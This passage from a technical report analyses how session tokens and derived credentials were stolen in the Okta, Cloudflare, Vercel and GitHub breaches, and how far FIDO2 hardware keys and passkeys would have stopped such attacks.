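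When someone opened a file from within a support case, Okta's support system recorded an event linked to that case. The intruder went directly to a tab that listed files, which produced a different kind of event with a different identifier. Okta's investigators searched for the first kind and found nothing suspicious for 14 days.

1Password's investigators made the same mistake. They made a new HAR recording, loaded its cookies into another browser, and showed that this was enough to repeat the attack. Then they checked Okta's log, which recorded no support engineer opening their original file until after the attack. To test the log, they downloaded the file themselves and confirmed that the download appeared, but they did so from the support case, the route that the log covered properly. They therefore ruled out Okta's support staff and settled on malware on the employee's Mac as the leading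 theory, even though a scan had found none.

BeyondTrust correctly identified Okta's support system as the likely source much sooner. Its administrator used FIDO2, which let it rule out a phishing site that relays logins, and its checks of the administrator's computers found no sign of a break-in. It rarely made HAR files, so the new one stood out. On 3 October it asked Okta's support staff to pass the matter to their security team, and it repeated its argument in calls on the 11th and 13th. Okta's deputy chief information security officer, Charlotte Wylie, told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that Okta had initially believed the alert did not come from a breach of its own systems.

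The investigation advanced on 13 October, when BeyondTrust gave Okta's security team an internet address that the intruder had used. Okta searched the support system for that address and found the service account on the 16th. Bradbury told The Record that the customers' initial findings "only got us so far". This is a weak defence, because BeyondTrust's Okta log had recorded the Malaysian address on 2 October. Okta ran the service that produced this log, so it could have searched the support system for the address eleven days earlier.

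On 17 October, after finding the account, Okta made a further mistake by cancelling session tokens only in the files it knew the intruder had opened. The next day it discovered that its logs were missing the final hours of the intrusion. When it filled the gap, it found more stolen files, and it cancelled their tokens on the 19th. The delay probably explains how the intruder could attack Cloudflare on the 18th, after losing access to the support system. Zaman and colleagues took the attack as a sign that the intruder still had that access, but a token copied earlier would have been enough to carry it out.

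Okta could have avoided this by signing out every customer's administrators on the 17th, which would have required each of them to log in one extra time. It had less reason than usual to trust its list of stolen files, because it had already drawn wrong conclusions from the same logs for two weeks.

### The list of support users

On 29 November Okta disclosed that the intruder had also taken a list of nearly everyone who used its support system. Bradbury said his team had rerun the intruder's reports by hand and noticed that one file the intruder downloaded was larger than the version in Okta's first investigation. According to TechTarget's *Okta: Support system breach affected all customers*, the intruder had run that report without the filters Okta's investigators had applied.

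The list covered all customers of Okta's two main products, except those in two separate environments for the American government. It contained no passwords or session tokens. KrebsOnSecurity reports that it gave only a name and an email address for nearly 97% of users, while TechTarget puts the share at 99.6% of customers.

Axios' *Okta says nearly all customers affected in October breach, not 1%* (2023) gives two figures that measure different harms, though it presents the second as a correction of the first. The intruder opened the files of fewer than 1% of customers, and that count did not change. The longer list, which covered nearly all customers, was useful mainly for phishing. Many of the people on it were Okta administrators, and Okta said that 6% of its customers, more than 1,000 companies, had administrators who logged in without a second factor. At those companies, one convincing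 email could lead to the same kind of access as the stolen cookies.

Okta later hired Stroz Friedberg, a forensics company, which found no further malicious activity, according to Okta's closing statement. By then, Okta had blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on its laptops and tied administrators' sessions to a network location. It also changed how long its support system keeps data. Okta's chief executive, Todd McKinnon, admitted to Cybersecurity Dive that the company's security work had been less mature in its general IT operations than in its product. The support system appears to have been part of those IT operations.

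### Cloudflare's second intrusion

Cloudflare quickly contained the attack of 18 October, but the intruder had also obtained other credentials. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas say in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare meant to replace all of the thousands of credentials leaked in the Okta breach but missed four: one access token and the credentials for three service accounts. They don't explain how these four leaked. Possible routes include an administrator's session in Okta and the HAR file itself.

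Cloudflare had left the four credentials in place because its staff mistakenly believed that nobody was using them. That was a poor reason to keep them, since cancelling an unused credential breaks nothing, and if something does break, the failure shows who was using it.

| Date in November 2023 | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 14 | Tried Cloudflare's Okta system and customer dashboard without success, and entered an isolated AWS account |
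| 15 | Used the token and a service account to enter the company's wiki and bug tracker |
| 16 | Created a new account that looked like an ordinary employee's |
| 22 | Installed Sliver, a remote-control program, on the server that ran these tools |
| 22 to 23 | Viewed 120 code repositories and packed 76 of them for download |
| 24 | Last known activity, at 10:44 UTC |

The token belonged to a connection with Moveworks, an outside service, and let the intruder through Cloudflare's gateway. The service account belonged to a connection with Smartsheet, another outside service, and had administrator rights in the bug tracker. Those rights allowed the intruder to create a spare account, in case Cloudflare cancelled the first, and to install Sliver.

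The intruder searched the wiki for words such as "secret", "token" and "remote access", and read 202 of its 194,100 pages. In the bug tracker, the intruder opened 36 of about two million tickets. Some were about replacing secrets and bypassing multi-factor authentication, and others described Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. The 76 repositories mostly dealt with backups, remote access, identity and the management of Cloudflare's global network.

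On 23 November, nine days after the intrusion began, the intruder added the Smartsheet account to a group of administrators. Cloudflare received an alert two minutes later and disabled the account within another 35 minutes. None of the intruder's earlier steps had set off an alert.

Cloudflare reports that the intruder failed to reach its global network or its customers' data, and it credits access controls, firewall rules and hardware keys. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate separately, which found nothing that Cloudflare had missed. Cloudflare still replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems and restarted every machine in its global network. The intruder had also tried to reach a data centre in São Paulo that was not yet in use. Cloudflare sent equipment from there back to its manufacturers and replaced it, although they found nothing wrong.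 It also deleted all the HAR files that employees had uploaded to its wiki.

Cloudflare believes a government was behind the attack, based on discussions with other companies and officials, but does not name one. Okta had said in October that it recognised the intruder from earlier attacks, but did not name the intruder either.

### Why one support provider leads to many customers

Intruders had reached Okta's customers through its support operation before. In January 2022 a group called LAPSUS$ took control of a computer belonging to a support engineer at Sitel, a contractor that answered support requests for Okta. The group used the engineer's computer directly rather than replaying stolen tokens from another machine. Okta (2022) initially said that up to 366 customers might have been affected, because Sitel engineers had opened that many customers' systems over five days. The investigation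 found that the group had controlled the computer for 25 minutes and had looked at two customers' systems.

The group could not reset a password or a second factor, change any settings or log in to a customer's account. Okta's support tool evidently limited what the group could do with an engineer's access. Zaman and colleagues write that Cloudflare's hardware keys stopped this attack, but that overstates the keys' role if the group never managed a reset at any customer.

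The 2023 intruder did far more because the files contained customers' own session cookies. Okta can restrict what a support engineer's account can do, but a customer administrator's cookie carries the administrator's rights, and limiting the support tool would not have reduced them.

After the Sitel incident, Okta dropped the contractor, took over managing contractors' devices and reduced what support engineers could see. In October 2022 it announced that it had completed its security plan (Okta, 2022). These measures addressed the previous intruder's route, a contractor's computer, but did little about a service account with a password or the cookies accumulating in support files.

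Bradbury noted in his first advisory that the support system was separate from Okta's production service, which the intruder had not affected. The separation protected the production service itself, but customers still lost control of their sessions on it. The session tokens uploaded to a support system usually belong to powerful accounts, because administrators are the ones who ask an identity provider for help, and they come from many companies at once. One stolen password let the intruder choose among 134 customers, none of whom had to click on a malicious link or install anything.

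CircleCI has a similar concentration of secrets, but it must keep customers' keys because their builds use them every day. Okta's support staff needed a HAR file only long enough to diagnose a fault, and rarely needed the cookie in it to stay valid. Okta had also issued many of these tokens itself, and in October it showed that it could find them in the files and revoke them. If it had done so automatically whenever a customer uploaded a file, the administrator would have had to log in again, and the cookie would have been useless to the intruder. Deleting files when a case closed would have been too slow for BeyondTrust, because the intruder was using its cookie within half an hour.

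### What has changed in HAR files since

Browsers now remove the most obvious tokens from these files. Basques and Emelianova, in *Network features reference*, explain that Chrome's developer tools leave out the two cookie headers and the Authorization header, which often carries other tokens, by default. Users have to turn on a setting to include them. If Chrome had worked this way in 2023, the administrators would probably have uploaded harmless files without thinking about it.

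Support staff sometimes want the headers that the new default removes. *What is a HAR file?*, from the data analysis software company Posit, tells customers how to export the file with its sensitive data intact, because Posit's engineers need those headers in most cases. Removing headers also misses some tokens. GitLab's *Create HAR files* warns that a session token may be in a web address or in the body of a message.

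Cloudflare's free sanitizer, which Johnson announced after the Okta breach, runs in the user's browser, so Cloudflare doesn't receive the user's tokens. By default it removes all session cookies and tokens. For the signed tokens of Cloudflare's own access product, it can instead remove just the signature. A support engineer can still read the user's identity and permissions, but a service that checks the signature will reject the token.

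Cloudflare's *Detect and sanitize HAR files* (2026) says that HAR files still routinely contain session cookies and other credentials. In March 2026 Cloudflare added a control for companies that route their employees' web traffic through Cloudflare. The control can block an employee from uploading a HAR file, or send the employee to the sanitizer first. The sanitizer marks each cleaned file, and the control treats the file as unsafe again if anyone edits it.

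## Credentials that outlive the session: the Vercel and GitHub breaches of 2026

Ending a session stops its token but usually doesn't stop a derived credential, which is one that an intruder obtained through the session. The intruder may have asked a service to issue a new credential, as CircleCI's intruder did with production tokens, or copied one from somewhere the session could reach. Okta cancelled the session tokens that an intruder had found in its support files, but Cloudflare still had an intruder in its wiki a month later because Cloudflare had missed four other credentials.

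Services usually keep a separate record of each credential. If an engineer has given a token to a program that makes nightly backups, the backups should not fail because she logged out of a website that evening. The common kinds differ in where they sit and how long they last:

| Credential | Usual location | How long it works | Does logging out of the browser end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth grant to another company's application | That company's servers | Usually until the user or an administrator withdraws it | No |
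| Refresh token | The disk or server of the program that uses it | Days, months or indefinitely, as the issuer decides | Usually not |
| Personal access token | Wherever the user pasted it, such as a script | Until its expiry date, if it has one | No |
| Command-line tool's token | A file or keyring on the user's computer | Hours to indefinitely | Usually not |
| Long-lived cloud key | A settings file, or a platform's environment variables | Until someone cancels it | No |
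| Secret in a code repository | Every copy of the repository, including its history | As long as the password or key itself works | No |

These kinds overlap, since OAuth grants often rely on refresh tokens, as do many command-line tools. OAuth grants are the hardest for their owners to track because the tokens are on another company's servers. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) points out that such tokens work without the user's password and stay valid after it changes, and that companies rarely review them after the first approval. An employee who changes her password after a suspected theft may therefore leave the thief's access intact.

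A personal access token is a string that a user creates on a settings page and gives to a script in place of a password. To revoke it, the user has to delete it on that page. Logging out of a command-line tool may delete only the copy of the token on that computer, in which case a thief's copy still works.

Engineers also leave working credentials in code. Arghire (2026), in *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub*, reports more than half a million in public repositories. Roughly 200,000 of them appeared after GitHub turned on a default check meant to stop engineers from uploading secrets. Mascellino (2026), in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate*, reports that GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, found 474 working keys for GitHub Apps, some with administrator access. A GitHub App is a program that a customer connects to GitHub, and it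 uses its private key to request short-lived tokens. If the key leaks, the tokens' short life offers little protection, because a thief can keep requesting new ones.

### From an AI tool to Vercel's customers

Vercel hosts websites and web applications and stores the environment variables they need to run. On 19 April 2026 it disclosed that an intruder had read some customers' variables after getting in through Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool a Vercel employee used.

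Vercel's bulletin (2026) confirms the later part of the attack route, and Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) covers the middle. The account of the beginning comes from *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) by Hudson Rock, which sells intelligence about infostealer infections.

| Step | Who reports it |
|---|---|
| February: the infostealer Lumma infects a Context.ai employee's computer | Hudson Rock |
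| March: an intruder enters Context.ai's AWS environment | Context.ai |
| The intruder copies OAuth tokens belonging to Context.ai's users | Context.ai, as "likely" |
| The intruder takes over a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account | Vercel; Context.ai adds that the intruder "appears" to have used a stolen token |
| The intruder enters the employee's Vercel account, then an internal Vercel environment | Vercel |
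| The intruder reads customers' environment variables | Vercel |

The account of the infection itself seems well supported, because Hudson Rock has the data that Lumma stole. The data includes browser history showing that the employee searched for and downloaded Roblox cheat scripts. The stolen credentials were for Google Workspace and three services that developers use.

Hudson Rock calls it "highly probable" that this infection led to the breach, mainly because it has no other infection on record for Context.ai and this one came a month before the intrusion. That is suggestive, but no company's records cover every infected computer. The list of stolen credentials also includes none for AWS, where the intruder turned up in March, although the Google login might have given access to AWS through single sign-on.

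Hudson Rock also emphasises that the employee could open the Vercel pages where Context.ai kept its own environment variables. This part of its argument is weaker, because a thief with that access could have read Context.ai's secrets but not those of Vercel's other customers.

Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's bulletin among its sources. But neither Context.ai's statement of 19 April nor Vercel's bulletin mentions malware. The infection is still the best available explanation for how the intruder got into Context.ai.

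### The "Allow All" grant

In June 2025 Context.ai released AI Office Suite, in which AI agents helped users make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to Context.ai, Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access to its Google Workspace.

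The intruder needed nothing from the Vercel employee's computer. The employee had approved the access before the theft, possibly months earlier, and Context.ai held the resulting token. Signing the employee out of every browser would not have cancelled that token.

In March, Context.ai noticed the intrusion into its AWS environment. It hired CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer, and shut down both the environment and the product. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken OAuth tokens too. Closing the servers removed Context.ai's copies of the tokens, but the intruder could still use any stolen copies.

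When Context.ai found the intrusion, it should have cancelled every token the product held. This would have done the company little harm, since it was retiring the product anyway. It might still have been too late for Vercel. Neither company has said when the intruder first used the employee's token, though Trend Micro places it in March.

An OAuth token lets a program do what the user permitted, such as reading email or files, but it isn't a login session. The intruder therefore needed a further step to get from the Google account to the Vercel account. Vercel confirms that access to the first led to access to the second but doesn't explain how. Trend Micro suggests single sign-on, credentials found in the employee's email or files, or another connected tool as possible routes. Access to someone's email is often enough to get into their other accounts, because many services send password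 resets and login links there.

### Variables that Vercel's customers had not marked sensitive

Vercel lets customers mark an environment variable as sensitive, which prevents people from reading its value afterwards. According to Trend Micro, customers had to turn this setting on for each variable. The intruder listed and decrypted variables that customers had not marked. Vercel calls these variables "non-sensitive", but they could still contain secrets, and it advised customers to replace any API keys, database credentials and signing keys stored in them.

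Reports disagree on whether Vercel had encrypted these variables. CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* reports that Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, said the company encrypts all stored customer data. Trend Micro quotes Rauch to the same effect but then describes the unmarked variables as unencrypted. Vercel's bulletin supports Rauch, since it refers to decrypting the variables. Whether they were encrypted made little practical difference, because Vercel's systems would apparently decrypt an unmarked variable for anyone with the right access. CircleCI's intruder, by contrast, had to take encryption keys from a running process.

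Vercel also warned its customers, as CircleCI had, that deleting a project or an account does not disable the secrets it contained. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects could have up to 1,500 credentials to check.

### Other stolen Vercel accounts

On 22 April Vercel announced that it had searched its logs more widely and found a few more victims of the same breach. It also found a few customer accounts that someone appeared to have compromised separately, without going through Vercel's systems.

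Rauch thought malware might explain the wider activity. According to CyberScoop, he said intelligence pointed to malware searching computers for "valuable tokens like keys to Vercel accounts". Once attackers had such a key, they used Vercel's API to rapidly list variables not marked sensitive, according to SC Media's *Further Vercel customer data compromise confirmed*. This route is shorter than the one through Context.ai, because a thief who takes a customer's own Vercel token can read that customer's secrets without breaking into Vercel.

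These separate thefts complicate one piece of evidence about when the main breach began. According to Trend Micro, OpenAI warned a Vercel customer, Andrey Zagoruiko, on 10 April that one of his API keys had leaked. He said the key had never existed outside Vercel. The warning came nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach, so somebody may have been spreading stolen keys before customers knew to replace them. But this is one person's report, and a thief could have taken the key through Zagoruiko's own Vercel account rather than in the main breach. The warning also doesn't show that Vercel knew of the breach by then.

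A seller using the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known criminal group, claimed responsibility and offered to sell what they said was Vercel's data, including source code and access keys. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, thought the seller was probably an impostor, and Trend Micro notes that known members of the group denied involvement. Vercel has confirmed with GitHub, Microsoft and others that nobody tampered with the software packages it publishes.

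Rauch also strongly suspected that AI had accelerated the attack, because the intruders moved so quickly and knew Vercel so well. Speed is weak evidence for this, since an ordinary script can list thousands of variables in minutes.

Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026, six months after disclosing it, and said it had finished all its remedial work. Its bulletin still describes the affected customers only as a "limited subset" and does not explain how the intruder moved between its internal systems.

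### A poisoned extension at GitHub

A month after Vercel's disclosure, GitHub announced a breach that began on an employee's device. According to GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026), on 18 May the company detected a poisoned extension for VS Code, a widely used code editor, on the device. The intruder copied internal repositories and claimed to have about 3,800, a number GitHub called "directionally consistent" with its findings. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* (2026) links the attack to a group called TeamPCP and notes reports that someone had offered the repositories for sale on a criminal forum.

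GitHub's announcement doesn't name the extension in its text, but the Japanese version, *調査報告：GitHub Enterprise Serverサイニングキーローテーション* (Wales, 2026), links to a security advisory for Nx Console, an extension for working with the build tool Nx. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) also identifies Nx Console, version 18.95.0.

A stolen derived credential had also made the malicious extension possible. Hsu (2026) explains in *Postmortem* that on 11 May malware from a poisoned npm package ran on an Nx contributor's computer and stole the token for GitHub's command-line tool. The attacker used it against GitHub within 74 seconds. On 18 May the attacker published the malicious version of Nx Console under the contributor's identity.

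Nx's records show the token in use until 16 May, a little over four days after the theft. On the 15th, whoever held it was using different software, which Hsu thinks could mean that the thief had sold it. The records don't show it in use on the 18th, so the attacker may have published the extension that day with another credential collected in the meantime. One of the attacker's first actions had been to add a job designed to copy the organisation's secrets out of GitHub.

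Hsu could not establish how the malware got the token. It could have read the tool's settings file, made the tool print the token, or searched the memory of a running copy. A keyring protects against the first method but not necessarily the others. Nx has since forbidden developers to use the tool directly and recommends running it through a password manager, which supplies the token only when the tool needs it. This is better than leaving a token on the disk, but the malware in Nx Console also collected the contents of 1Password if its command-line session was open, so a developer could have lost far more than one token.

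### Minutes online

The malicious version was on Microsoft's extension marketplace for about 18 minutes and on Open VSX, an alternative marketplace, for about 36. Someone at Nx noticed it after getting an unexpected email from Microsoft, which notifies publishers of every upload. Open VSX sends no such email, and the Nx team did not think to check it until they had dealt with Microsoft's marketplace.

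The malicious version reached many computers even in that short time, because editors can update extensions automatically. Microsoft counted 28 installations, but Nx's data showed about 6,000 activations. Each start of the extension counts as an activation, so a single computer may account for several, and Microsoft's count may leave out updates. The number of victims is probably between the two.

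GitHub detected its compromised device on the day the extension appeared, and replaced its most important secrets that day and the next. CircleCI took 19 days from infection to close the engineer's account. If replacing the secrets ended the intruder's access to GitHub, they copied thousands of repositories in little more than a day.

### The credentials that GitHub has not named

GitHub promised to publish a fuller report once its investigation ended. Searches have not found one, and neither the original announcement nor the 26 May update identifies the credentials the intruder used.

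Hsu's list of what the extension collected offers some candidates:

- GitHub tokens from files, environment variables and the memory of running programs
- SSH keys
- AWS and Google Cloud credentials
- tokens for publishing npm packages
- the contents of files where developers keep environment variables

Browser cookies are not on the list, so there is no good reason to call this the theft of a browser session. It seems most likely that the intruder used a GitHub token or an SSH key, since either can download a repository directly. But the extension also installed a backdoor, a program that lets an attacker send commands to the computer, so the intruder could have copied the repositories through the employee's own device without taking a credential from it. A defence that makes tokens fail on other machines would obstruct the use of a stolen token, but not copying through the backdoor.

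### What the repositories contained

GitHub reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' own repositories, but some of its internal repositories contained information from customers, such as extracts from support conversations. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adds that the stolen material included configuration data as well as source code.

On 26 May GitHub announced that it was replacing several keys because of the repositories the intruder had attacked. One was the key that signs GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that customers run on their own machines. Customers had to install a new public key to receive further updates. GitHub described this as a precaution and did not say that the intruder had the old key. It probably could not rule that out, though, since it put every Enterprise Server customer to this trouble.

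GitHub also told these customers to expect more frequent security updates in the following months. It gave no detailed reason, though someone who has a program's source code can search it for weaknesses, and replacing keys doesn't prevent that.

Repositories can also hold personal records. *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that intruders used stolen credentials to enter Meta's repositories and took source code and information about 1,500 people, mostly Meta employees in the United States. At the security company CrowdSec, someone copied about 170 private repositories through a former employee's account, using a token linked to the wave of npm attacks that had reached Nx, according to *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (The Hacker News, 2026).

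### How the three breaches compare

| Breach | First machine | Token taken | What it opened | Whose secrets the intruder took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircleCI, 2022 | A CircleCI engineer's laptop | Single sign-on session cookie | Production systems | Customers' |
| Vercel, 2026 | Probably a Context.ai employee's computer | OAuth token held for a Vercel employee | The employee's Google account, which led to Vercel's systems | Customers' |
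| GitHub, 2026 | A GitHub employee's device | Not disclosed | About 3,800 internal repositories, if the token was the means | Mainly GitHub's own |

Of the three companies, Vercel was in the worst position to notice the theft. CircleCI and GitHub could each examine the device where the breach began and cut off their own employee's access. Vercel could have withdrawn Context.ai's permission in its Google settings at any time, but the evidence of the token theft was in another company's AWS environment. That company did not recognise it until after Vercel had lost its customers' secrets.

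## Hardware security keys, which prove who is logging in

An obvious response to these breaches is to give every engineer a hardware security key, a small device that holds a private key nobody can copy out and signs a login challenge when its owner touches it. This would largely stop thieves from using fake login pages to get into developer platforms as engineers. They could still get in with copied cookies, because the security key is used only during login.

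### A login, step by step

Most of these keys follow the FIDO2 standard. Its WebAuthn part governs the exchange between the website and the browser, and its CTAP part governs the exchange between the browser and the key.

The engineer first registers her key with a site. The site sends her browser a random number, called a challenge, and the browser passes the request to the key with the site's address. When she touches the key, it creates a new pair of cryptographic keys for that site alone. The private key stays in the device, and the site stores the public key with her account. The site can also ask for attestation, a signed statement of the device's make and model, so a company can accept only certain models.

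W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the current WebAuthn standard, sets out what happens when she later logs in:

1. The site generates a new random challenge, which should be at least 16 bytes long, and sends it to her browser.
2. The browser writes a short record containing the challenge and the address of the page that asked for the login.
3. The browser computes a hash of the record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record, and passes it to the key.
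4. She touches the key.
5. The key signs the hash together with some data of its own, including a hash of the site's domain name and a flag for the touch.
6. The site checks the challenge, the address, the domain, the flag and the signature.

The standard includes test examples. Decoded, the browser's record in one of them reads:

```
{"type":"webauthn.get",
 "challenge":"OcDnUhQXulTUPo3JUXT0I97pvzzYBP9tZchXyav01Ag",
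 "origin":"https://example.org",
 "crossOrigin":false}
```

The security key signs its own data followed by the SHA-256 hash of a record containing the site's address and the login challenge. Changing one letter of the address makes the signature invalid, and an attacker can't reuse an old signature because each login has a different challenge.

### Why a relayed login fails

A hardware security key protects the engineer from a fake page that relays her login to the real identity provider, even if she doesn't notice that anything is wrong. The attacker's server can fetch a genuine challenge and pass it to her browser, but the browser lets a page use only the credentials that belong to its own domain, and she has never registered her key with the fake one. If a faulty key signed anyway, the signed record would contain the fake address and the identity provider would reject it. A six-digit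 code, however, isn't tied to an address, so she can type it into any page, including the fake one.

The protection depends on the browser having the right address. In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) bypassed it by installing their own certificate in the victim's browser and intercepting traffic for the genuine address. The browser then accepted their server as the real site, and the relay worked. This attack requires access to the victim's computer, and with that access, copying the cookies is usually easier.

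They reviewed other attacks on FIDO2 and found a similar result. Nearly all need either malware on the victim's device or an attacker close by, for instance within Bluetooth range. The important exception is a fake page that reports a fault with the key and asks for a password instead, which Berladskyy and Aßmuth rate as easy. This attack defeats the site's password login rather than FIDO2, but the engineer still loses her account. The thief can then register their own key, which keeps working after she changes her password. A company gets the full benefit only if it requires keys and turns off the weaker ways of logging in.

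### The record at Google and Cloudflare

Google told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that it had seen "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since it began requiring keys in early 2017. That is an impressive record for a company with more than 85,000 employees, but it covers only about a year and a half and depends on Google's ability to detect takeovers. Google also gave no figure for the years when employees used one-time codes. It said employees might have to use the key again, depending on how sensitive an application was and how risky the user seemed at the time, so the record can't be credited to the login check alone.

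Cloudflare (2022) provides more detailed evidence from an attack on its own employees. On 20 July 2022, at least 76 employees received text messages within a minute, with links to cloudflare-okta.com, a domain registered less than 40 minutes earlier. Three employees entered their passwords, which the page immediately sent to the attackers over Telegram. Cloudflare's logs showed the attackers trying to log in with correct passwords and failing because they did not have the employees' security keys.

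This shows that a stolen password was useless at Cloudflare, but the attack didn't test the address check. The fake page asked for one-time codes, which Cloudflare does not use, and there is no sign that the attackers tried to relay a challenge to anyone's key. The evidence that a relay would fail is mainly the design of the standard. A very similar attack breached Twilio, a communications company, at about the same time. The contrast suggests that security keys helped Cloudflare, though Cloudflare does not say what second factor Twilio's employees used.

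After an employee entered the code, the page would also have downloaded AnyDesk, a program for controlling a computer remotely. None of Cloudflare's employees reached that step, and the company says its security software would have blocked the installation. If it had failed to, the attackers could have used sessions that an employee had already opened with a key.

### Passkeys that sync

A key pair created under FIDO2 is also called a passkey. The private key can be stored in a phone or password manager instead of a hardware key, and many phones and password managers copy it to the user's other devices through a cloud account. These synced passkeys resist fake login pages as well as hardware keys do, because the browser applies the same rules about addresses.

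Synced passkeys offer less protection than hardware keys against copying of the private key. Berladskyy and Aßmuth consider such copying practically impossible with cloud storage, which seems too confident. Okta's service account password probably leaked from a personal Google account, and the Nx Console malware could steal the contents of an open password manager. A synced passkey is better protected than a saved password, but it still depends on the security of the account and devices that hold it.

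Copying a hardware key is much harder. *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (Yadav and Seamons, 2023) cites an attack that cloned a Google Titan key, which took ten hours, $12,000 of equipment and possession of the key. An infostealer can't carry out that attack. W3C's consumer example uses synced passkeys, but in its workplace example the employer mails each employee a security key with a passkey that can't leave it. The signed data also includes a flag for whether a passkey can sync, so an employer can refuse any that can.

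### The cookie after the touch

The standard lets the site decide what to do after verifying the signature, and the site can set an ordinary session cookie. That cookie is not tied to the key, so a thief can replay it without the key.

Hardware keys alone do not stop intruders from getting in with stolen session tokens. An intruder could use the Okta session of BeyondTrust's administrator even though the administrator had logged in with FIDO2. At CircleCI, a hardware key would not have prevented the malware from copying the engineer's cookie.

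*FIDO2 With Two Displays* (Hackenjos, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) calls this reliance on one check at login "session authentication" and describes it as "fundamentally flawed in the presence of malware". The designers of FIDO2 did not set out to solve that problem. Yadav and Seamons point out that the specification concentrates on remote attackers and assumes that the browser and its extensions are trustworthy.

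A stolen session can even give the thief a key. Yadav and Seamons tested how ten popular services let a logged-in user add another hardware key:

| What the service required | Number of services |
|---|---|
| Nothing further (GitHub, Basecamp, Login.gov, 1Password) | 4 |
| The account password | 5 |
| Not applicable, because it allowed only one key (Twitter) | 1 |

Only four of the ten services emailed the user afterwards. The services may have changed since 2023. The researchers attacked through a malicious extension in the victim's own browser, but a thief replaying a stolen cookie would often look the same to the service. A key the thief added would be a derived credential that outlasts the session, and later logins with it would look exceptionally secure. Services can prevent this by requiring a touch of an existing key before they accept a new one. Notifying users seems a poor substitute,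 because participants in two studies, of 80 and 20 people, failed to detect the attacks from existing error messages and emails.

### A touch before each sensitive action

The stronger claim is that engineers should touch the key before each sensitive action as well as at login. This is a form of step-up authentication. CircleCI introduced step-up authentication for production access after its breach, but did not say whether it used hardware keys.

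At CircleCI, the action that most needed protection was generating a production access token. If the service had required the engineer to touch a security key for each token, it would have answered the intruder's request, sent with the stolen cookie, with a new challenge. The intruder's browser couldn't have signed the challenge without the key, which would have been in the engineer's laptop or pocket, so the service would have refused to issue the token. CircleCI says the intruder was working remotely, so requiring a touch would probably have stopped the attack at this step and prevented the theft of customers' secrets.

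That conclusion depends on how CircleCI would have built the check, which would have needed to cover every way of obtaining a token, including any API. Okta's administrator console blocked BeyondTrust's intruder, but Okta's API accepted the same cookie. Each token would also have needed its own touch. Services often let one step-up check last for a while to spare users repeated prompts. If one touch had unlocked token generation for an hour, a cookie that the malware copied during that hour could have been enough to generate a token. A production token already on the laptop would also have let the intruder avoid the check.

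A USB or Bluetooth key also has an advantage over an approval prompt on a phone. W3C notes that the key works only at short range, whereas attackers can trick users into approving login requests that start somewhere else. CircleCI's intruder could have triggered a phone prompt from another country, and an engineer who regularly generated production tokens might have approved it out of habit.

### Malware that waits for a genuine touch

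The intruder at CircleCI also had malware on the engineer's laptop, and could have tried on-device misuse once replay failed. The simplest method would have been to wait until the engineer next needed a production token for work. The engineer would touch the key, the service would issue the token, and the malware would copy it. If it was a bearer token, the intruder could then use it as they had used the cookie. Since the engineer generated these tokens regularly, an opportunity could well have come up in the six days before the theft.

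Malware can also trick a user into touching the key to approve an action they never requested. In the bank transfer attack that Hackenjos and colleagues describe, the user enters one transaction, the malware sends the bank a different one, and when the bank asks for confirmation, the malware displays the original details. Banking malware such as ZeuS and SpyEye did this extensively. On an engineer's laptop, malware could request a production token while the screen showed a routine login. A typical hardware key has no display, so the engineer could not independently check what the touch would approve.

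Mahdad, Jubur and Saxena demonstrated a similar deception at login in *Breaching Security Keys without Root*, using malware that ran without administrator rights. According to Berladskyy and Aßmuth, the malware opened a hidden browser at the service the victim wanted to use, while an extension sent the victim's visible browser to a lookalike page. The victim touched the key to log in to the page they could see, but the signature logged in the hidden browser. The key itself does little to prevent this kind of trick. *CTRAPS* (2024) lists eight weaknesses in CTAP, including that it does not authenticate the program that communicates with the key, and reports attacks carried out on six keys from makers including Yubico and Google.

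These attacks are harder for an intruder than replaying a cookie. The malware has to stay on the laptop undetected, it may get only one action from each touch, and an unexpected prompt might make the engineer suspicious. The attacks also seem to be rare. Yadav and Seamons found that about half of 211,026 Chrome extensions had enough permissions to attack FIDO2 in the browser, but found no evidence that any were doing so. Requiring a touch before issuing each production token would still have been worthwhile at CircleCI, since nothing in the company's report suggests that its intruder was prepared for that.

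Hackenjos and colleagues propose countering misleading prompts with a second screen. The user checks the details of each sensitive action on two devices, such as a laptop and a phone, and the service proceeds only if the user approves on both. They built a version on top of FIDO2 and used a tool for analysing security protocols to prove that an attacker who controls only one device can't carry out a fraudulent action. The proof assumes that the user reads both screens. The scheme also doesn't keep what appears on the devices secret, so malware on the laptop could still copy a production token that the engineer had correctly approved.

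### OpenAI's requirement for cyber users

OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (30 April 2026) announced an optional setting for ChatGPT accounts that also covers Codex, the company's coding tool. The setting turns off passwords and requires users to log in with a passkey or hardware key. It also shortens sessions and alerts users to new logins.

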